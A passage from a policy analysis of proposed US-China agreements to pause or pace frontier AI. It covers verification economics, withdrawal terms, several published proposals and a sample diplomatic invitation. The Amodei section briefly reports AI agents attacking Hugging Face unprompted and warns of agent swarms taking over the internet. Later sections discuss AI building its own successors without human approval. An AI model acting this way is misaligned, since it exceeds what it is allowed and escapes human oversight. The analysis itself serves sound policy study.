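At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. A year later, with much more computing power, it would need only 8.6 months. The visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed, but the time available to notice a breakout has shrunk by more than a quarter.

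Whether the follower is tempted depends on what it expects from each outcome. Gan gives mutual restraint a value of 2.5, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A follower that the leader catches in time ends up in the race. Cheating does not pay as long as

chance of escaping detection ≤ (restraint − race) / (breakout − race) = 1.5 / 2.2 = 68 percent.

Inspectors therefore need only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time to remove the expected gain from cheating. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, and many officials would want inspectors to have much better odds.

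When there is less time, the same 32 percent requires more intensive monitoring. Gan measures intensity as the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme. Both countries gain 1.5 from restraint compared with racing, so they will not monitor each other if the cost exceeds that gain. At his assumed cost of monitoring, the highest intensity they will accept is 0.056 exposures a month.

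| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. It could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the two countries would never enter it if monitoring cost twice as much. It could also last until month 25.5 if they agreed to do the same amount of safety research and monitored that too, since restraint would then be safer and worth more.

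#### An agreement between equals

If the two countries were level, either could move ahead on the first day of a breakout, and no amount of monitoring would catch it in time. An agreement between equals can therefore hold only if a small lead is not worth much. Let D be the lead that would be decisive, in months of full-speed progress, and let w be the shortest warning time for which both will pay, 6.9 months in the example. Gan assumes that research capacity doubles every year, and his formula for the last month in which the agreement holds then becomes

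last month = 12 × log₂[(2^(D/12) − 1) / (2^(w/12) − 1)].

If a lead of 12 months is decisive, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is about 0.49, so the agreement holds until month 12.4. If six months is enough, D is smaller than w and the agreement cannot begin. But if monitoring cost half as much, w would fall to about 3.4 months, and by the same formula even the second pair of countries could sustain a pause for about 11 months. Cheaper monitoring can therefore determine whether near-equals reach an agreement.

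The dates are much less reliable than the mechanism. Gan says the values he assigns to survival and control aren't based on evidence, and he chose the cost of monitoring for illustration. That cost covers only resources and leaves out the military risk of being inspected. If China thought a chip count would expose it to tighter controls, it would pay for less monitoring and the agreement would end sooner.

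Fear of catastrophe helps sustain an agreement less than one might expect. When Gan's model uses the risks from the scenario it is based on, in which an open race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart the race. The follower therefore has no reason to fear being caught, and the agreement cannot work until about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. At the assumed cost, it then lasts only until month 10.4. A government that stresses the danger of the race to its rival may therefore make its own threat to resume racing less believable.

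### Plan A and a five-year pause

The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI development, published Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. In Gan's summary, the two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 once models matched the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and researchers would work in the open.

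Gan proposes a test for this plan but does not say whether the plan passes. Throughout the pause, a successful breakout would have to take longer than a restart plus the shortest warning time that both countries will pay for. His main example fails that test after a year and a half. If the two countries are equals and a 12-month lead is decisive, his formulas leave only about one month of warning after four years. For the plan to pass then, monitoring would have to cost less than a sixth of what he assumes.

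Plan A could slow this down. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that chips in data centres would eventually contain software that lets either government halt them. If the software worked, a country that detected a breakout could switch off its rival's declared chips instead of trying to outrun the rival. Gan's problem would remain for undeclared chips.

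Untracked chips could matter even if they are a small share of the total. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary on a news site, says that the plan would track 98.5 percent of chips. In Gan's model, quadrupling a research programme's computing power only doubles its speed. By that rule, a secret programme with the other 1.5 percent would work at about 12 percent of full speed, close to the 13 percent he assumes for the follower's own research. This is a worst case, since one country would have to control every untracked chip and use them all for research.

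The same summary says that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is more pessimistic. He reports that, according to the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist, and important work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. He also objects that each government would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips. This is probably the weakest point in verification, because later checks cannot find a chip that nobody counted at the start.

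### The right to leave

Governments are more willing to sign an agreement if they know how they can leave it. Finke argues that this matters especially for AI, because a government's view of the risks and benefits may change quickly. A state that cannot leave lawfully is also more likely to break the rules. He imagines a ceiling on computing power that China and the members of NATO have signed, and recommends these terms:

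1. The first phase lasts five years.
2. During that time, a new organisation proposes the conditions under which the parties would raise the ceiling.
3. If they cannot agree on the conditions, they can extend the limit for two years or end it.
4. Any party may withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

He chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

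The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice of withdrawal, while New START required three months. Longer notice protects the other parties better, but in AI two years would be about six doublings at the recent pace, and few governments would agree to hold back their own development for that long after a rival had announced it was leaving.

Lawful withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breakout because the other government hears about it in advance. A state could still prepare before giving notice, for example by stockpiling chips and planning its next training run. Finke sees the same problem with a fixed-term limit, since companies that expect it to expire will prepare for that. Inspectors would need to watch for preparations as well as violations.

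An easy exit also makes each side less sure that the other will stay in the agreement. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal over extraordinary events, and it left the Iran nuclear agreement while Iran was complying. Chinese officials who remember both withdrawals may want the right to leave but doubt an agreement that gives Washington the same right. They might prefer a first term much shorter than five years, because each government would have to trust the other for less time.

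### What an invitation could promise

Some promises can take effect almost at once. The two governments could exchange lists of their largest data centres, let inspectors count the chips at a few of them, and agree on how much notice each must give before withdrawing. An inspector who found far more chips than the list showed would have good evidence that the list was wrong, though none of these measures would prove that nobody was training a forbidden model.

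Other promises need time, because neither government can yet verify that a busy data centre is only serving customers, or that the other has no secret site. Officials in both countries would not believe an invitation that offered such assurance from the first day.

An interim freeze may not cover the time engineers need to develop better verification methods. If that takes two years and computing power keeps growing, the catch-up time in Gan's main example falls from 12 months to 5.7. By then, the agreement would no longer be worthwhile unless the new methods were also much cheaper than he assumes. In the meantime, each country would have to rely mostly on intelligence to know whether the other had stopped.

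A six-month freeze is easier to defend because the catch-up time would fall only to about 10 months, and either government could let the freeze expire if inspections were going badly. The limited freeze that Iran accepted in 2013 also had a first term of six months, and the parties extended it while they negotiated the 2015 agreement. But inspectors in Iran already knew about the main enrichment plants.

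The two countries could also limit the growth of computing power during the freeze. In Gan's model this would stop the loss of warning time altogether, because the follower catches up faster only when it has more chips. Large new data centres are hard to hide, so each side could use satellite images to check part of the other's compliance. American companies would strongly object to losing capacity they need for customers, and China would object to stopping with fewer and weaker chips.

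## Proposed invitations to China, and how each might be answered

The United States has not invited China to limit frontier AI, but researchers, think tanks and the head of an AI company have published proposals that could become an invitation. This section compares them by what China must do first, what the United States does first, what counter-offer China is likely to make, who could say yes, and what happens if China refuses. The counter-offers are guesses, based mainly on what Chinese officials have said about chips and unequal rules.

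### Talk, and widen the lead

Chris McGuire would hold narrow talks with China on AI safety while tightening chip controls. Writing before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and considered three ways to make it take limits seriously. The United States could let China catch up and hope it keeps its promises, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, or apply "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in its controls and extending its lead to 18 or 24 months. He prefers maximum pressure, arguing that once Chinese leaders feared American AI, they would welcome talks that restrained it even modestly and would be afraid to cheat.

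The arithmetic of a freeze partly supports him. If the gap is eight months and both governments expect it to grow to 18, a freeze saves China from falling another ten months behind. But it also denies the United States that extra lead, and the United States would have to stop while its policy was working. McGuire's main reason for Washington to want a deal is the danger that terrorists could use AI to build a biological weapon, which is a better argument for controlling the release of models than for limiting their development.

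A wider gap would give inspectors more time to detect cheating, an advantage he does not mention. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower six months behind needs about a year to catch up once it starts cheating. A follower 18 months behind would need much longer.

McGuire's plan is weak as an invitation because China would gain little by accepting. In 1979 NATO offered to cancel its new missiles if talks succeeded. McGuire, by contrast, would keep export controls out of the talks altogether, so China would face the same controls whether or not it joined them.

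Washington has since done much of what McGuire recommended, by keeping chips off the agenda and tightening the rules in November. Paul Triolo warned in May, according to Domino Theory, that a similar strategy from Anthropic, which publicly blamed Chinese progress on loopholes and illicit copying, would make technical safety talks harder. Beijing has kept talking so far, which counts against Triolo's warning. It has also shown no new interest in limits, but a few weeks is too short to test McGuire's theory.

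### Talks on testing

Scott Singer's proposal would be the easiest for China to accept. He compares tests of AI models to crash tests for cars, but says the AI tests are still immature and mostly unstandardised. Officials could compare how they organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Singer wants Washington to prepare with the AI companies, which know best what would give away their secrets, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

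Bessent has already put something close to this on the agenda of the US-China dialogue. These exchanges would not limit anything, but shared tests would be useful preparation for a ban on models with a certain ability, because the two governments would need to agree on how to detect that ability.

The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank that leans Democratic, goes a step further in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*. It wanted the September talks to produce five things:

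1. An emergency line for AI safety.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down.
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A promise by both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control.
5. A joint statement by the two presidents.

The governments agreed to create the emergency line. They did not mention pacing, but their texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which is broad enough for either side to raise pacing. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the same dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

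### Chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider easing export controls in return for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they did not stop China from building powerful AI. This is the only American proposal here that would offer China what it has asked for since 2024.

Most of the other writers oppose it. McGuire expects China to take the chips and ignore the pact. Anthropic argued in a May memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products out and both governments would become reluctant to regulate. Sheehan objects that safety work takes a sustained desire to solve the problem, so China would do the work badly if it agreed to it only as a concession.

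Sheehan's objection is strong for testing and research, where a half-hearted effort is nearly worthless. It is weaker for a ceiling on computing power, because a government can obey a ceiling grudgingly, as Washington and Moscow did with limits on missile launchers, though whether it obeys depends on what inspectors can see.

The harder problem is that the United States could not take the chips back. Renting out computing power in American data centres would be easier to undo, because the owner could end the service at once. The owner could also see some of what the customer was running. But McGuire counts remote access among the loopholes he wants to close, and the November rule restricts one form of it. China would also be reluctant to depend on computers that Washington could switch off.

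A president could offer some of this without a new law, since the Commerce Department issues the licences, though many in Congress would object. The current administration shows little sign of wanting to. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Washington made the offer, Beijing would probably ask for better chips and lighter checks.

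### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods, has drafted the most demanding proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades. The main terms are these:

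| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in monitored sites |
| Research that advances general AI or undermines verification | Banned |

The treaty would set a low ceiling on training computation, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. An unmonitored group with sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the ceiling with the chips running at full speed, roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

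The proposal also bans research because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now, and those sixteen chips could complete it in about a week. To enforce the ban, inspectors would also have to monitor researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

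The draft would give China some things that Baruch's plan denied the Soviet Union. China would sit with the United States on an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Because the council approves surprise inspections, each government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Both would still have their own intelligence.

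But the treaty would freeze China's position while it is behind. Both countries could keep using existing models, including the better American ones, but China could not train models to match those. The United States would therefore keep its present lead for as long as the treaty lasted. MIRI says the treaty would cede the American technological lead, but that is true only of the lead the United States expects to have later.

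China might therefore propose a higher ceiling so that its companies could catch up before the ban began, much as it finished its nuclear tests before signing the test ban. It could also ask for an end to chip controls, since countries in the coalition would have access to computing power. Both leaders would have to agree, and a formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate.

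MIRI admits that the political will for its draft agreement does not exist and suggests proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures. An invitation might be better without the draft's enforcement clauses, under which the coalition would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out and could move from sanctions to other ways of disrupting their programmes. A Chinese official would recognise the chip denial, because the United States already applies it to China.

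### Pacing with the controls kept

Dario Amodei's proposal has had the clearest Chinese reply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies should slow down but not stop. His reasons were that AI was starting to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of work on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger.

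Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, with government support, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. But Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to protect American models from theft and unauthorised copying, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

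Beijing answered within two days. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for all parties to work together and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper as adding that the aim was to exclude China from global AI governance.

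These replies attacked the chip controls and the motives behind the essay. They did not address whether China would slow down if the controls went away, so they are poor evidence about pacing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised, on China's behalf, the practical question of what cooperation would look like if Washington also restricted Chinese access to computing power. Amodei would probably answer that the controls keep the American lead large enough to make slowing down safe. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, a question close to Patell and Guest's worry about a preventive war.

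Amodei's message is less persuasive in Beijing because his company, Anthropic, would benefit from weaker Chinese rivals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted that an earlier Anthropic call to slow or pause development came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. The suspicion that Anthropic is acting out of commercial interest is understandable but weakly supported, because a real pause would also frighten investors.

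In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed an American law with compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with the US may be better, although the project's own Plan A puts the international agreement first. One reason to start with the US is that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from.

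Such a law would need no Chinese consent. In August Yuyuantantian, the state-linked account, demanded proof that American companies obey the same rules, and the law would answer that demand. Washington could thus meet a Chinese condition without appearing to make a concession. But Congress would have to pass the law, and Trump, who said after Amodei's first essay that "whoever wins AI, wins", would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

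### China's proposals, and an invitation from Beijing

China's official plans focus more on access and governance than on limits. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing nations build their abilities. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at a summit in New Delhi he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large developing economies. China has also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization.

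Open models are hard to reconcile with limits on development, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using and modifying it whatever governments later agree. But when the organisation opened, Xi also said that AI must stay secure and "always under human control". According to the Center for American Progress, some experts took this as a hint that Beijing might restrict Chinese open models if they became dangerous.

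The closest thing to a Chinese offer on limits is in the August post by Yuyuantantian, which complained about Anthropic but also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. If Beijing turned this into an official invitation, Washington would first have to show that its own companies faced disclosure and audits. The Center for American Progress thinks much of this is already under way, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law requires independent audits from January 2028. China could go first by restricting its own models that are good at hacking, which would also protect Chinese networks.

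Washington would probably answer with a narrower offer of bilateral talks that left out chips and the United Nations and dealt with "distillation", the training of one model on another's answers. Trump could agree to that, but a promise to regulate would be harder for him because he told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed "anything to control or stifle SI".

An American refusal could still help Beijing, which could show developing countries that it had offered rules and been turned down. If the invitation also required an end to chip controls, Beijing might have included that demand to make Washington refuse. Washington could find out by accepting joint testing and seeing whether China still insisted on ending the controls.

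China would also run the risk that Mastro describes. McGuire already attributes Beijing's interest in dialogue to a desire for technology it lacks. An American official who agreed could take a Chinese invitation as proof that the controls were working and recommend more.

| Proposal | China first | United States first | Likely counter-offer | Who could say yes | On refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
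| McGuire | Attends without chips on the agenda | Tightens controls | Relief from controls | Officials who run the dialogue | Controls stay, as they would anyway |
| Singer | Sends technical experts | Does the same | Fairer access to American models | The same officials | Each country tests alone |
| Chips for safety | Accepts checks | Eases some controls | Better chips, lighter checks | The president and Xi | China builds its own chips |
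| MIRI draft | Confidence-building, then locates its chips | The same | Higher ceiling, end to controls | Both leaders and the Senate | No treaty |
| Amodei | Nothing at first | Evaluators and slower development | Pacing without chip controls | Companies and Congress, later both leaders | Washington slows only as far as its lead allows |
| Chinese invitation | Restricts dangerous open models | Audits its companies | Bilateral talks without chips | The president, Congress for new rules | Beijing takes its case to other countries |

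### A worked invitation

A more promising invitation might combine parts of these proposals, as in the outline below. The outline is a design exercise, not a recommendation, and its dates and quantities are only examples.

1. After the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, the president writes privately to Xi.
2. The letter sets no precondition. China need not pause training, declare its chips or promise to accept a limit.
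3. From 4 January 2027, one American company keeps a large new data centre switched off for 60 days. China may reply with any similar step.
4. The talks begin with one subject: whether an AI system may develop a more capable successor without people approving the main steps.
5. Trade officials discuss chips separately, on a date of their own.
6. The first session opens on 22 February, while the data centre is still off.

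#### The letter

A private letter would give Xi time to answer before the press knew about it, as Johnson's letter to Kosygin did in 1967, though either government could leak it. Bessent is the obvious person to follow up the letter, since he already deals with He Lifeng, but his department helped to write the November chip rule. Another envoy would keep the AI talks more separate from chip controls but would have a weaker relationship with the Chinese side.

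The invitation sets no precondition because Iran kept adding centrifuges while Washington waited for a halt. China could keep building during the talks, but it could also do so without them.

#### The data centre

China could probably use satellites to tell from a large site's heat and cooling equipment whether it was running. If the site held the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, its chips would be worth about $1.6 billion at the price in the MIRI draft. Assuming the chips stay useful for five years, leaving them idle for 60 days would waste about $50 million of their value, which the government could reimburse.

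The shutdown is far too small a step to prove that the United States would never exploit a decisive lead, and the company could train its models elsewhere. But it shows that Washington can get a company to hold something back, and it gives Xi something to match. Lindskold and Finch's experiment suggests that Washington should announce the shutdown without making it conditional on what China does.

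A mutual chip count would be more informative, but it could expose restricted American chips in China, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse. Publishing research on AI control would be easier. The Center for American Progress thinks it could help even if China published nothing in return, since Chinese developers could build the methods into their open models. But because publishing could help without any Chinese concession, Beijing would learn little from it about American restraint.

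#### The subject

China accepted the nuclear test ban when it applied equally to everyone and did not hold China to a smaller arsenal. A rule about AI that builds its own successors has both features. It also responds to Xi's demand for human control and resembles one of Amodei's proposed speed limits. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party should fear a runaway system because it could threaten the party's hold on power, and that the party probably sees rushed American companies as the likeliest source of one. On that reasoning, the talks would offer Beijing some influence over a danger it cannot control alone.

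The session could open with an American briefing on the Hugging Face attack, followed by questions from the Chinese side. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks honestly showing what American companies are seeing is a good way to influence China.

American companies would object that they are ahead in using AI for research and would lose more. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because satellites cannot show whether a person approved a training run. The first round could therefore aim only for a shared definition and a plan for testing compliance.

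#### Chips and the date

In 2024 Chinese officials had nowhere else in the AI talks to raise their complaint about chips. A separate meeting on chips would let them raise it without making every discussion of AI depend on the result. Washington could also warn Beijing privately that it was preparing new chip rules, so that Chinese officials would be less likely to think their attendance had led to them. It would have to withhold the details, or buyers would stockpile chips. Lee's question about cooperation under restrictions would remain unanswered, since Washington would not have promised to relax any of them.

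Setting a fixed date worked with Kosygin, though other events may also have influenced him. Late February comes after the tariff truce expires on 10 January and after the Lunar New Year, which leaves time for a trade dispute to break out or be settled first.

#### Replies prepared in advance

| Beijing's reply | Washington's answer |
|---|---|
| Accepts | Announce the talks jointly, send technical experts, and extend the shutdown if China takes a step of its own |
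| Wants chip controls lifted first | Bring the chip meeting forward and keep the date for AI |
| Wants the UN to lead | Begin with two countries and report the results to the UN |
| Wants equal rules for companies | Put American and Chinese audits on the first agenda |
| Wants concessions on Taiwan | Decline, and leave the invitation open |
| Does not answer | Ask once more through another country, and let the shutdown end on schedule |
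| Refuses | Keep the incident channel, say nothing in public, and choose a date to ask again |

Most of these answers to a counter-offer accept part of it, and doing so is the best available test of whether China is serious. Responding quietly to a refusal avoids repeating 2020, when the American envoy publicised a photograph of China's empty seats. Critics would say that China could then refuse without consequence. Threatening new chip controls would add a consequence, but it would also make attendance look like surrender, and China already expects more controls.

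#### Neither government has asked for limits

The largest objection to the whole design is that neither government has said it wants limits on development. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi calls for human control, but his published plans contain no ceiling on what AI may do. Reagan, who did not want a test ban, did not match Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. A Chinese leader who did not want a limit would likewise not reciprocate if a data centre were switched off.

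Bessent gave a different reason on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." As the Center for American Progress points out, this could mean that Chinese cooperation would change the American position, or that nothing would. A private letter would be an easy way to find out whether he is right about China, but an administration would have little reason to send one unless it was prepared to hold back too.
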